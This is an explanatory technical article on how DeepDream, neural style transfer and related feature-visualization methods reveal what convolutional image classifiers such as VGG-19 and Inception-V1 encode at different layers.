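# DeepDream and neural style transfer as probes of what convolutional networks encode at different depths

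## Convolutional networks and two ways of questioning a layer

DeepDream and neural style transfer, both from 2015, make pictures using a neural network already trained to classify photographs. Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka introduced DeepDream in a Google blog post, *Inceptionism* (2015). It changes an image so that a chosen layer of the network responds to it more strongly. In the best-known examples, animals appear in a cloudy sky. Neural style transfer searches for an image that combines the layout of one picture with the colours and brushwork of another. It grew out of a model of visual texture that Gatys, Ecker and Bethge presented in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015).

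DeepDream and neural style transfer are also experiments on the network, though most people first met them as art or photo apps, because the picture each produces depends on what the chosen layers respond to and what information they keep. Judging how much such pictures can teach us is harder and requires some background on what a layer is.

### From pixels to feature maps

A convolutional network receives an image as a grid of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. Its first layer holds a few dozen small filters, each a block of weights covering, say, 3 × 3 pixels in all three colours. At every position in the image the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them, adds up the products and adds a constant. The sum comes out large where the patch resembles the pattern in the weights. Rectification (ReLU, for "rectified linear unit") then replaces every negative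 sum with zero. For filter j at position p:

aⱼ(p) = max(0, bⱼ + Σ weight × input), summed over the patch around p and over all input channels.

Each such number is an activation, and the grid of activations from one filter is a feature map, or channel. The next layer takes the stack of feature maps as its input, so a 3 × 3 filter in the second layer of a network with 64 first-layer channels has 3 × 3 × 64 weights. Without rectification, any stack of convolutions would be equivalent to one larger linear filter, so there would be no benefit to adding layers.

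Pooling layers at intervals in the network shrink the maps. The usual kind keeps only the largest activation in each 2 × 2 block, which halves the width and height and discards where in the block the response occurred. Below, "unit" means either a whole channel or one neuron at one position, treated as a single detector.

The networks discussed here learned their weights by training on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The version used was from a yearly recognition contest and has 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes. The last layer produces one score per class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts all the weights in small steps to make the correct label more probable. It compares the labels only with this final output. Nobody specifies what a filter in a middle layer should respond to, so researchers have to study the trained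 network to find out.

Style transfer used VGG-19. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) introduced it as one of a family of networks built to test the effect of depth. Its sixteen convolutional layers all use 3 × 3 filters and form five blocks of 2, 2, 4, 4 and 4 layers, each followed by a pooling layer. Three fully connected layers, in which every unit takes input from the whole previous layer, then classify the image. The name conv4_1 refers to the first convolutional layer of the fourth block. Small filters reduce the number of weights. With C channels in and out, three stacked 3 × 3 layers cover the same 7 × 7 patch as a single 7 × 7 layer but need 27C² weights instead of 49C².

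DeepDream used Inception-V1, also called GoogLeNet, which Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) describe in *Going deeper with convolutions*. It has 22 layers with weights and roughly a twelfth as many parameters as the network that won the ImageNet contest two years earlier. Each of its Inception modules runs 1 × 1, 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 filters and a pooling step side by side on the same input and stacks the results. Module 4c, for instance, outputs 512 channels on a 14 × 14 grid: 128 from the 1 × 1 filters, 256 from the 3 × 3, 64 from the 5 × 5 and 64 from the pooling branch. Channels in the same Inception layer can therefore draw on patches of quite different sizes, which doesn't happen in VGG-19.

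### How much of the image a unit can respond to

The patch of the input that can influence a unit is its receptive field. For a network with a single path from input to output, Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive its width as

r = 1 + Σₗ (kₗ − 1) · Jₗ,

where kₗ is the filter width of layer l and Jₗ is the product of the strides of all earlier layers. Stride is the distance a filter moves between one position and the next: 1 for VGG-19's convolutions, 2 for its pooling layers. Jₗ is thus the number of image pixels between neighbouring positions in the map that layer l reads.

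Working through VGG-19 takes a minute. The first layer, conv1_1, has r = 1 + 2 = 3. The second convolution adds 2 more, for 5. Pooling has width 2 and adds 1, for 6, and from here on each step in the map spans 2 pixels, so conv2_1 adds 2 × 2 and arrives at 10. The other convolution of that block brings 14 and the pooling layer 16. Steps now span 4 pixels, and conv3_1 reaches 16 + 8 = 24. Three more convolutions at 8 pixels each and a pooling layer at 4 give 52, and conv4_1, with steps of 8 pixels, adds 16 for 68. The same routine takes the field to 124 after the fourth pooling layer and to 156 at conv5_1. (For the sister network VGG-16, which has one convolution fewer in each of the last three blocks, this arithmetic ends at 212 pixels, the value that Araujo and his co-authors list.)

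| Layer | Channels | Map size | Receptive field (pixels across) | Activations per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1_1 | 64 | 224 × 224 | 3 | 3.2 million |
| conv2_1 | 128 | 112 × 112 | 10 | 1.6 million |
| conv3_1 | 256 | 56 × 56 | 24 | 0.8 million |
| conv4_1 | 512 | 28 × 28 | 68 | 0.4 million |
| conv5_1 | 512 | 14 × 14 | 156 | 0.1 million |

The standard input is 224 pixels wide. Whatever its training, a conv1_1 unit can't respond to anything bigger than a tiny patch of edge or colour, and a conv3_1 unit can't respond to a whole dog unless the dog appears very small in the image. These size limits alone explain some of the difference between shallow and deep layers in DeepDream pictures.

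An image of this size consists of about 150,000 numbers. As the last column shows, the output of conv1_1 contains about twenty times that many, and the output doesn't become smaller than the image until conv5_1. The early layers are therefore unlikely to lose much information about the image.

These widths are upper limits. Pixels near the centre of the field have more routes to the unit than pixels at the edge. With two stacked filters of width 3, the middle pixel reaches the output by three routes and each outermost pixel by one. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that influence falls off from the centre roughly like a bell curve and fills only a fraction of the theoretical field. A conv5_1 unit can in principle respond to something 156 pixels wide, but most of what affects it probably lies well inside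 that width.

### Changing the image while the weights stay fixed

Training uses back-propagation. After the network has processed an image, a backward pass through the layers uses the chain rule to calculate how a small change in each weight would change the error. DeepDream and style transfer use the same backward pass but keep the weights fixed. The experimenter chooses a score that depends on the activations and calculates its gradient with respect to the pixels. This gradient has the same shape as the image and gives, for each colour value of each pixel, how fast the score would rise if that value increased.

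Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, write out how the gradient passes each kind of layer. At a convolution, it passes back through the same filter, flipped. At a rectification, it continues wherever the forward input was positive and stops wherever the input was zero or less. At a max-pooling layer, it goes entirely to the position that supplied the maximum. Then comes a step in image space,

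x ← x + η · ∂f/∂x,

where x is the image, f the score and η a small step size. (To make a score smaller, one subtracts.) The new image opens different rectifiers and produces different winners in the pooling blocks, so the gradient has to be computed afresh before the next step, and so on for as long as the experimenter likes.

The score can be anything with a usable gradient, such as one unit's activation, a whole layer's activations, or the distance to some target, but it has to be chosen with care. Simonyan and his co-authors maximized the raw score of a class instead of its probability after the softmax. The probability can also rise when the scores of the other classes fall, so maximizing it may produce an image that merely looks unlike those classes. When they tried it, the results were visually unremarkable.

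A second difficulty is that nothing in the gradient keeps the image looking like a photograph. Mordvintsev and colleagues report that starting from random noise and pushing towards a class doesn't work very well unless they also require neighbouring pixels to be correlated, as they are in natural images. This kind of constraint, called an image prior, makes the pictures legible, but it also means that part of what one sees in them comes from the experimenter rather than the network.

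### Maximizing and matching

With this machinery one can put two different questions to a layer.

One way to question a layer is to search for an image that makes it, or one of its units, respond as strongly as possible. This method, activation maximization, goes back at least to *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* by Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009). They looked for the input of fixed norm that most activates a chosen unit, and argued that this input is a good "first-order representation" of what the unit does. For a first-layer unit, this input is just the unit's filter, scaled, but units in higher layers have no such simple solution. To their surprise, most of nine random starting points led to roughly the same pattern. They also fed each unit's best pattern to the other units and found that it mostly excited the unit it was made for. This was the right check, but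 their networks were small and not convolutional, with units from at most the third hidden layer, and were trained on handwritten digits and 12 × 12 pixel patches. The result may well not carry over to a network with hundreds of channels per layer and photographs as input. Simonyan and his co-authors applied the method to a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, maximizing a class score minus a penalty on the image's norm, and got pictures that each combined several aspects of a class.

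The other question is which images the layer doesn't distinguish. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, record the activations Φ(x₀) that a photograph x₀ produces at some layer, throw the photograph away, and search from random noise for an image x that minimizes

‖Φ(x) − Φ(x₀)‖² + λR(x),

where R is the image prior and λ its strength. This is feature inversion. If the search succeeds, x and x₀ are nearly the same as far as that layer is concerned, and any visible difference between them is a difference the layer has (nearly) discarded. Running it several times gives a sample of the images that the layer treats as equivalent. Earlier researchers had inverted neural networks in the 1980s; what Mahendran and Vedaldi added was the image prior and its application to the deep networks of the day.

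In a follow-up, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, put both questions into one formula. Matching minimizes the squared distance between Φ(x) and a target Φ₀. Maximizing minimizes −⟨Φ(x), Φ₀⟩, the negative inner product, where Φ₀ now says which components to push and how hard. If Φ₀ selects one component, this is activation maximization; if Φ₀ holds the activations of a given photograph, the search exaggerates whatever the layer already found there, and DeepDream belongs to that family. Multiplying out the squared distance shows how close the two are:

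‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² = ‖Φ(x)‖² − 2⟨Φ(x), Φ₀⟩ + ‖Φ₀‖².

The last term is constant, so matching is equivalent to maximizing with a penalty on the size of the response. The penalty gives the search a natural end, at a distance of zero. Maximizing alone can push the activations far beyond the range that photographs produce, until the prior or the experimenter stops the growth. Matched images therefore stay closer to training conditions, at least in their activations. Maximized images give a clearer view of a single unit, but under conditions that may never arise.

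Style transfer builds on matching and on earlier research into visual texture. The vision scientist Béla Julesz conjectured that one can fully describe a visual texture with statistics of how pixel values occur together, regardless of where in the image. Javier Portilla and Eero Simoncelli later built a working model on that idea, using hand-designed statistics computed on the outputs of a fixed bank of filters. To make a new sample, one searches for an image with the same statistics as the original. If the statistics are the right ones, a human viewer should take the result for the same texture. Gatys and colleagues kept this method but replaced the fixed filters with the channels of VGG-19.

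### Present, detected, used

People who look at these pictures tend to confuse three claims. In a photograph of a red fox, for example, the colour of the fur is *present* in a layer if some procedure can recover it from the activations. A unit *detects* the colour if it responds strongly to red fur and weakly to most other things. The network *uses* the colour if altering or removing that information would change the classification.

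Presence is the weakest of these. In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) trained a second network to reconstruct images from the first network's representations. It could recover colours and rough contours even from the predicted class probabilities. A good deal of information about the image therefore survives to the output, though a trained decoder can also fill in details from what it has learned about photographs. For example, it can guess yellow from a high probability for "lemon". And information can survive without any later step depending on it.

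The absence of a distinction from a layer, on the other hand, is informative. In VGG-19 each layer takes input only from the layer before it, so a distinction that disappears at conv4_1 can't influence the classification. However, a search matches activations only approximately, and later layers can amplify small differences. Mahendran and Vedaldi point to experiments in which imperceptible noise in an image changed the predicted class.

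Maximization provides only half of the evidence needed to claim that a unit detects something. It finds an input that excites the unit, but doesn't show that other inputs fail to. The input it finds can also be surprising. When Mordvintsev and his colleagues generated images for the class "dumbbell", the dumbbells came with muscular arms attached, presumably because the training photographs had so often shown the two together. The label alone would have misdescribed what raises that class's score.

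Finding out what a network uses requires an intervention. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) covered parts of an image and recorded how the classifier's output changed, which reveals the regions that matter for the decision. Using the gradient takes less computation, since one backward pass ranks all the pixels by their influence on a class score. Simonyan et al. published such rankings as saliency maps, but they hold only for small changes around the given image. Both techniques also measure the influence of pixels rather than of units inside the network. Showing that the network relies on a particular intermediate unit would require changing that unit's activation and leaving the rest alone, which neither DeepDream nor style transfer does.

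## How DeepDream amplifies what a layer detects

In *DeepDream*, an article adapted from his book *The Artist in the Machine*, Miller dates the first DeepDream code to the early hours of 18 May 2015. Mordvintsev, then an engineer on Google's SafeSearch team in Zurich, gave his program a photograph of a cat. The result had two sets of eyes on the cat's head, another on its haunches, and dog-like features all over its body. Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) announced the release of the code on 1 July in *DeepDream*. The code is a notebook, *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, which runs on the Caffe neural-network software and lets anyone supply an image, choose the layers and set the number of iterations. The notebook is still in Google's *deepdream* repository, which the company archived in December 2023.

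### A single step

The notebook loads Inception-V1 and, by default, works on the output of module 4c (inception_4c/output). It runs the network forward only as far as that layer, so the class scores play no part. For a picture 1,024 pixels wide and 575 high, the layer's 512 channels each cover a grid of about 64 × 36 positions, which makes roughly 1.2 million activations. Call the list of all of them a. The notebook's stated aim is to maximize the L2 norm ‖a‖, the square root of the sum of the squared activations. It is easier to work with

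f(x) = ½‖a(x)‖² = ½ Σᵢ aᵢ²,

because the derivative of f with respect to aᵢ is just aᵢ. In the code this takes one line, which copies the layer's activations into the place where the software expects the layer's gradient. The backward pass then turns them into a gradient g with respect to the pixels. The program never calculates f itself. A unit with an activation of 10 gets ten times the push of a unit with an activation of 1, and a silent unit gets none.

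The image then changes by

x ← x + 1.5 · g / mean|g|.

Dividing the gradient by its mean absolute value makes each colour value move by 1.5 on average, on a scale from 0 to 255. Without the division, the amount of change would depend on the layer and on how active it already is, so a step size that barely altered the picture at one layer could ruin it at another. The division also makes maximizing ‖a‖ equivalent to maximizing ½‖a‖², because their gradients differ only in length. After each step, the code clips the colour values to the range from 0 to 255.

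Before each step, the code also shifts the whole image by a random amount, up to 32 pixels horizontally and vertically. Pixels that leave at one edge re-enter at the opposite one. After the step, the code shifts the image back. *Feature Visualization* (2017), a later article on optimizing images for parts of the same network, explains why this helps. Fine-grained noise dominates an image optimized without any constraint, and units respond strongly to it although it resembles nothing in a photograph. An important cause of the noise seems to be the checkerboard patterns that pooling layers and filters with a stride above 1 produce in the gradient, though this is not fully understood.

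Neighbouring positions in module 4c lie 16 pixels apart in the image, so a shift of up to 32 pixels moves the picture by up to two cells of that grid. Each shift puts the checkerboard on different pixels, so it tends to average out, while a pattern that activates the layer wherever it falls on the grid keeps growing.

### Working at four scales

The program first makes three smaller copies of the photograph, each reduced by a factor of 1.4 from the one before. The four sizes, called "octaves", are about 373, 522, 731 and 1,024 pixels wide for the 1,024-pixel example. Starting with the smallest copy, the program takes ten steps and then subtracts the unaltered copy from the result, which leaves only the detail the steps added. It enlarges this detail, adds it to the next larger copy of the photograph, takes another ten steps, and continues this way up to full size.

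Without the octaves, everything the network adds would be roughly the same size in pixels. Units in module 4c have receptive fields 235 to 299 pixels wide, depending on the branch, calculated by adding up filter widths and strides along the widest path through the network. A 299-pixel field covers 80% of the width of the smallest copy and 29% of the width of the full-sized picture. Ten steps on the smallest copy can therefore produce an animal that fills much of the frame, and the steps at larger sizes add smaller animals, or eyes and fur, on top of it.

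The subtraction lets the program enlarge only the added detail and start each octave from a new, sharp copy of the original photograph. If it enlarged the whole processed image each time, the result would carry over the blur of the 373-pixel copy.

The objective has no term that keeps the result close to the photograph. *Sensory Optimization* (2019), a paper that compares DeepDream with making art, mentions a variant of gradient ascent that limits how far the image can drift from its starting point. The 2015 code has no such limit and relies on stopping early. Forty steps that each change the colour values by an average of 1.5 levels can move them by at most about 60 levels out of 255 on average, and by less where steps cancel. This is enough to draw a dog in a cloud while usually leaving the cloud recognizable.

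### Why a faint resemblance grows

Mordvintsev and colleagues described the process as a feedback loop. If a cloud looks slightly like a bird, the first step makes it look more like one, the layer then responds more strongly, and the next step pushes harder in the same direction. A simplified layer shows how this works. Suppose the layer is linear, a = Wx, with no rectification and no constants. Then

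f(x) = ½‖Wx‖², ∇f(x) = WᵀWx, and one step gives x ← (I + ηWᵀW)x,

where η is the step size and I the identity matrix.

The singular value decomposition of W supplies a set of mutually perpendicular patterns v₁, v₂, … in image space, the singular directions, each with a number σᵢ that measures how strongly the layer responds to that pattern. They satisfy WᵀWvᵢ = σᵢ²vᵢ, and every image is a sum of them in some proportions cᵢ. A step multiplies each proportion separately:

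cᵢ ← (1 + ησᵢ²) cᵢ, and after n steps cᵢ has grown by (1 + ησᵢ²)ⁿ.

Take η = 0.1 and two patterns, "bird" with σ² = 4 and "cloud" with σ² = 1. Each step multiplies the first by 1.4 (the match with the ratio of the octaves is a coincidence) and the second by 1.1. Ten steps multiply them by about 28.9 and 2.6. Suppose the photograph contains ten times as much cloud as bird:

| Steps | Bird (σ² = 4) | Cloud (σ² = 1) |
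|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 1.61 |
| 9 | 2.07 | 2.36 |
| 10 | 2.89 | 2.59 |
| 20 | 83.7 | 6.73 |

The bird overtakes the cloud at the tenth step. If the photograph had contained a hundred times as much cloud as bird, this would have taken twenty steps. If it had contained no bird at all, the bird's proportion would have stayed at zero however long the process ran.

The photograph sets the starting proportions, and the network sets the growth rates. Both affect the result of a short run, but in a very long run only the largest σ matters, and almost any photograph ends up as the same picture. This is the power method, a standard way of finding the dominant direction of a matrix. DeepDream pictures come from runs of intermediate length, so they reflect both the photograph and the network.

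Unlike this model, the real network has no single W that applies to every image, because each step can change which rectifiers are active and which values the pooling blocks pass on. A pattern absent from the original photograph can therefore appear if changes that strengthen other units happen to activate the right rectifiers. Because the filters act locally, different patterns can also come to dominate different parts of the picture, so one cloud may turn into a bird while the one next to it turns into a fish.

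Step normalization makes the stronger pattern outgrow the weaker one more slowly. It multiplies the entire gradient by one number, so within each step the patterns grow in the same ratio as they would without it. But the gradient gets larger as the layer responds more strongly to the image, so the effective η shrinks. In the two-pattern example, the bird grows by about the same amount at each step rather than by the same factor, so it still pulls ahead, but far more slowly than in the table. Clipping eventually stops the growth of individual pixels.

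### What different layers produce

In the 2015 post by Mordvintsev and colleagues, targeting a low layer added strokes and simple ornaments to a photograph of grazing antelopes and a painting by Georges Seurat. Targeting a high layer produced complex features and sometimes whole objects. In a picture of clouds, it produced composite animals, which Mordvintsev and colleagues gave names such as "Pig-Snail", "Camel-Bird" and "Dog-Fish".

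The notebook repeats the comparison on a single photograph of the sky, first with the default layer and then with a lower one, inception_3b/5x5_reduce. The lower layer brings out edges and textures and gives the sky an impressionist look. The photograph and all the settings stay the same, so the difference must come from the layers. It is less clear how much of the difference reflects what the layers have learned, because their receptive fields also differ. The lower layer has 32 channels with receptive fields of 59 pixels, while module 4c has 512 channels with fields of up to 299 pixels.

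The post also shows that the subject of the photograph affects the result. Horizons tended to fill with towers and pagodas, rocks and trees became buildings, and birds and insects appeared among leaves. In the linear model, these results would come from differences in the starting proportions. A horizon presumably looks a little like a skyline, and a leaf is shaped somewhat like a wing.

Mordvintsev and his colleagues used at least two networks. MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory trained one of them on photographs of places, and according to the notebook, that network produced many of the post's pictures. It is unclear from the post which network turned the horizons into towers. If it was the one trained on places, the towers may be due as much to the training photographs as to the horizons.

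### Dogs and places

The post attributes the cloud animals to the network having learned mostly from pictures of animals. "Mostly" may be too strong for ImageNet, whose standard classes also include many vehicles, buildings and household objects, but dogs are prominent among them. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, count 120 dog breeds among the 1,000 classes, though Miller gives 118. In 2012 the contest's organizers replaced 90 other classes with dog breeds to test whether programs could tell very similar classes apart. Szegedy and colleagues illustrate how hard this can be with the Siberian husky and the Eskimo dog, two of the breeds, which look almost alike.

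*Why DeepDream Dreams of Doggies* (2020) attributes the dogs in DeepDream pictures to this decision and puts dogs' share of the dataset at 12%. That figure is their share of the classes. Each class had between 732 and 1,300 training images, so dogs made up between 7% and 12% of the images.

Frequency can't be the whole explanation. The same essay points out that ImageNet also has many classes of household objects, which seldom appear in the pictures. It suggests that this may be because these objects have little in common. All birds have eyes and beaks, whereas a saxophone and an umbrella share hardly any parts. This fits the objective, because maximizing the sum of squares over a whole layer favors patterns that excite many channels at once, and an eye or a patch of fur could help identify dozens of classes. The need to separate 120 breeds may also have led the network to devote more channels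 to snouts, ears and coats than the number of dog photographs alone would suggest. These explanations are compatible, but the pictures alone aren't enough to tell them apart.

A different training set produces different pictures. Mordvintsev and his colleagues show results from the places network, which the post labels "Places205-GoogLeNet", so it shares its architecture with the ImageNet network. Its images consist largely of arches, towers and other architecture. *Why DeepDream Dreams of Doggies* adds examples from networks trained on places and on cars, and no dogs appear in them. The comparison would be cleaner if someone had run the same photographs through the same layer of both networks with identical settings, which neither source does. Still, the contrast is large, and it is hard to see what other than the training data could account for it. (Architecture has effects of its own,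 which show up when researchers leave the weights random.)

### Noise, zooming and guide images

DeepDream can also start from random noise, so that no photograph contributes the starting proportions. Mordvintsev and his colleagues did this with the places network and described the outcome as purely the result of the network. That is nearly right, since noise favours no recognizable object, but the particular noise still influences which building forms where, and the octaves and shifts still shape the picture.

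Another variant feeds each output back in as the next input. The notebook runs the full four-octave procedure, enlarges the central 95% of the result to fill the frame, and repeats this 100 times, for 4,000 steps in total. According to the notebook, the original image becomes irrelevant after a while and some patterns recur more often than others, "suggestive of basins of attraction", meaning that many different starting images seem to lead to the same few outcomes.

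The linear model predicts something similar for long runs, but the zoom alone would also remove the photograph. After 100 enlargements, only 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6% of the original width remains in the frame, about 6 pixels out of 1,024, so the photograph's disappearance is weak evidence of attraction. Seeing the same patterns return is better evidence, although the notebook doesn't measure how often they do.

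A third variant gives the user more control. By 28 July 2015, when a blogger wrote about it in *Guided Deep Dreams* (2015), Google had updated the notebook with a way to steer the process by a second picture, the guide. The updated *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)* passes a photograph of flowers through the network as far as inception_3b/output and stores the activations. Let y(q) be the list of the guide's activations in all channels at position q, and a(p) the corresponding list for the image under construction. For every position p the program finds the position q* in the guide whose activations have the largest inner product with a(p), and uses y(q*) as the gradient there. The objective is therefore

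f(x) = Σₚ max_q ⟨a(p), y(q)⟩.

In ordinary DeepDream the push at position p is a(p), so the image exaggerates what it already contains. With a guide, the push comes from whichever part of the guide most resembles that spot. The blogger found that a well-chosen guide could suppress the dogs without any change to the network or its training data, so the dogs depend on the objective as well as the network. Rectification blocks the gradient of inactive units, so the guide can strengthen or neglect channels that are already active at a position but can't directly switch on the others.

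### A later version with a different objective

Many people now learn the method from *DeepDream*, a tutorial for TensorFlow, Google's later neural-network software. The tutorial describes the idea much as the 2015 post does, but its code does something different.

| | *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)* | TensorFlow |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Inception-V1 | Inception-V3 |
| Default layers | inception_4c/output | mixed3 and mixed5 together |
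| Objective | sum of squared activations | mean activation of each layer, added up |
| Divides gradient by | mean absolute value | standard deviation |
| Step size on the 0–255 scale | 1.5 | about 1.3 |
| Scales | 4, ratio 1.4 | 5, ratio 1.3 |
| Steps per scale | 10 | 50 or 100 |
| Carried to the next scale | added detail only | whole image |

Changing the objective to a mean matters most, because the derivative of a mean is the same for every activation. Each active unit in a layer therefore receives an equal push, whether its activation is 0.1 or 10. In the linear model the gradient becomes Wᵀ1/N, where 1 is a list of ones and N is the number of activations. This gradient doesn't depend on x, so every step adds the same pattern to every photograph and the feedback loop disappears.

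In the real network, the photograph still determines which rectifiers are open and therefore which units receive a push. But a unit that barely responds now counts as much as one that responds strongly. The result would probably follow the photograph's most prominent features less closely than in the 2015 version, though the tutorial doesn't compare the two. Drawing conclusions about a network from a "DeepDream image" therefore requires knowing which objective produced it.

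The tutorial also shows why the extra steps are needed by starting with a version that has no octaves. It lists three faults in that version's output: the image is noisy, its resolution is low, and its patterns all have the same granularity. For large images, the tutorial computes the gradient tile by tile and applies random shifts so that the borders between tiles don't show.

### What a whole-layer picture can show

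Mordvintsev and his colleagues originally claimed only that the method gives a "qualitative sense" of the level of abstraction a layer has reached. Their examples support this, subject to the reservation about receptive fields. The way the objective works makes stronger interpretations hard to support.

*Convolutional neural networks applied to modification of images* (2024) reports running DeepDream on a picture of the Aztec sun stone, targeting one layer of Inception-V3 at a time. One result contained spheres, and the paper infers that the targeted layer had learned the concept of a sphere. But the sun stone is a round disc carved with rings and circles, so channels that respond to curved outlines would already have been active, and the objective amplifies the most active channels most. A picture of a bookshelf might have led to a different conclusion about the same layer. At most, the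 spheres show that some combination of channels in the layer responds to round, shaded shapes. There may be no single channel that detects spheres, and the same channels may respond equally well to other things.

The absence of a pattern from the dream is even less informative. A channel with zero activation on the chosen photograph contributes nothing to the gradient, so a layer could contain an excellent saxophone detector that never affects a dream made from a picture of the sky. Even among active channels, a channel's influence on the dream has little to do with its importance to the classifier. Suppose one multiplies the incoming weights and bias of a 4c channel by ten, and divides every weight that later reads this channel by ten. Because rectification preserves positive scaling, the network classifies every image exactly as before. But the channel's contribution to the DeepDream gradient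 becomes a hundred times larger, because its activation and the activation's derivative each grow by a factor of ten. Two networks that classify every image identically can therefore produce different dreams.

Running many photographs through the same layer would reveal more of its channels, since each photograph activates a different selection, but each resulting image would still mix contributions from several hundred channels. Finding out what an individual channel responds to requires maximizing that channel alone. *Feature Visualization* recommends the DeepDream objective for studying a layer as a whole and uses the single-channel objective for most of its own images.

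## What optimized images show at each depth

Studying a single neuron, channel or class takes the same procedure as DeepDream with a different score. *Feature Visualization* sets out the usual choices:

- one neuron, channel j at position p: f(x) = aⱼ(p)
- one channel: f(x) = Σₚ aⱼ(p)
- one class k: f(x) = Sₖ(x), the class score before the softmax

The neuron objective changes the image only inside one receptive field. The channel objective rewards the pattern at every position, so the image fills with copies of it. The neuron objective often gives a clearer image when the arrangement of things matters, as for a unit that responds to dogs on leashes.

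For classes, Simonyan and colleagues preferred the raw score to the probability Pₖ, which can also rise when other classes' scores fall. The gradient of log Pₖ shows how large this effect can be:

∇ log Pₖ = ∇Sₖ − Σₘ Pₘ ∇Sₘ, summed over all classes m.

If the network gives "husky" a probability of one half, half of the push goes into making the image less like a husky. *Feature Visualization* also raises the possibility that optimizing probabilities produces poor images simply because the softmax makes the optimization harder.

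An optimized image contains only what raised the unit's score, plus whatever the prior contributed. An alternative is to look at the training photographs that excite the unit most, but these also contain things that didn't cause the response. If they all show dogs on grass, we can't tell from them whether the unit responds to the dog or the grass.

### Noise that excites a unit

The checkerboards that pooling leaves in the gradient are only part of the reason why unconstrained images fill with noise that excites the unit. Some arithmetic suggests a more general one. Take a unit that computes a weighted sum of an image's 150,000 colour values, with weights of equal size w and signs in no particular order. Changing every value by one level out of 255, each in the direction of its weight's sign, raises the sum by 150,000w. An unrelated photograph might have values around 50 levels away from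 the mean, but their contributions have mixed signs and mostly cancel, leaving a sum of about 50 × √150,000 × w ≈ 19,000w. So a change too faint to notice has almost eight times the effect of an ordinary photograph, and it looks like noise because the signs are in no order. (Real units aren't linear, and neighbouring pixels in photographs are correlated, so the numbers are only rough.)

In 2013, Szegedy and others showed that imperceptible changes to a photograph can make a network misclassify it (recounted in Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025, *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*). In 2015, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune produced fooling images, which people can't recognize but a network classifies with high confidence.

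A unit may therefore respond to almost nothing but dogs in a million photographs, and still respond more strongly to a patch of static. Calling it a dog detector is useful for predicting how it responds to ordinary photographs, but can mislead when someone designs the input to deceive the network.

### What each prior adds

The simplest prior is a smoothness penalty, which means maximizing f(x) minus λ times the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels. This suppresses noise but also penalizes real edges. A jump of 100 levels between two pixels adds 100² = 10,000 to the sum, while the same change spread over ten steps of 10 levels adds 10 × 10² = 1,000. Soft edges in such a picture may therefore come from the penalty rather than from what the unit responds to. Blurring the image after every optimization step has a similar effect. A bilateral filter, which blurs but preserves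 strong edges, reduces the problem.

Random transformations add small rotations and changes of scale to DeepDream's shifts, so only patterns that excite the unit under all of them keep growing. *Feature Visualization* used shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to 5 degrees and changes of scale of up to 5%, followed by a second, smaller shift. This prior can make a unit seem more tolerant of such changes than it is. A unit might respond to a line at one exact angle and far less to the same line two degrees away, and the finished picture would not show the difference.

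The third technique changes the coordinates in which the program takes its steps. It stores the image as a set of waves, from coarse to fine, instead of as pixels. Let cₙ be the amplitude of wave n in the image and sₙ its typical amplitude in photographs. The program adjusts zₙ, where cₙ = sₙzₙ. By the chain rule the gradient for zₙ is sₙ times the gradient for cₙ, and a change in zₙ moves cₙ by another factor of sₙ, so one step changes the amplitude by

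Δcₙ = η · sₙ² · ∂f/∂cₙ.

A fine wave that is typically a tenth as strong as a coarse one grows a hundredth as fast for the same gradient. The article used the Adam optimizer, which evens out the step sizes in zₙ, so its ratio should be closer to a tenth. The program treats colours in a similar way, using correlations between colours measured in the training set. The resulting representation is called the decorrelated Fourier basis.

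The change of coordinates in principle alters only the path to the maxima, not their location. Because the search stops after 2,560 steps, long before it converges, the path determines the picture. *Feature Visualization* leaves open whether the technique only speeds up the search or also acts as a prior. Used alone, it seemed to reduce fine noise. It adds the balance of coarse and fine detail, and of colours, found in photographs.

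Learned generators add the most to the image beyond what the unit requires. Nguyen and others (2016) used a second network G, trained to turn a list of numbers z into a realistic image, and searched for the z that maximized the unit's activation f(G(z)). This limits the search to images that G can produce. The results are the most photorealistic, but a viewer can't tell which parts the unit required and which parts G supplied, because they usually appear together in photographs. If a dumbbell image made this way included an arm, the arm could have come from G.

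It may also be possible to get legible pictures without a prior on the image. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025) soften the all-or-nothing behaviour of rectifiers and pooling during the backward pass only. On ResNet-50, a later convolutional network, ten steps of this method produced recognizable ostrich necks and eyes, while the ordinary gradient produced mostly noise. However, the softened direction is no longer the gradient of the score, so the method builds its assumptions into the backward pass instead of an image prior.

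### From edges to objects

With the Fourier basis and random transformations, the team behind *Feature Visualization* made pictures for the channels of Inception-V1. Google's short announcement of *Feature Visualization* summarized the outcome as a sequence in which the network detects edges, then textures, patterns, parts and finally objects. The first layer of a network trained on photographs reliably contains edge filters. From module 3a onwards, *Feature Visualization — Appendix* gives these examples:

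| Module | Labels given to example units |
|---|---|
| 3a, 3b | small local textures, more complex in 3b |
| 4a | bookshelves, dog eyes, text and rivets, birds |
| 4b | architecture, fluffy rope, trees, billiard balls |
| 4c | palm trees, wheels, dogs on leashes, houses |
| 4d | dog snouts, primates, snake heads, restaurant dishes |
| 4e | turtle shells, ice cream and bread, cat fur, sombreros |
| 5a | candles, balls, brass instruments, traffic lights |
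| 5b | none; "mostly nonsensical collages" |

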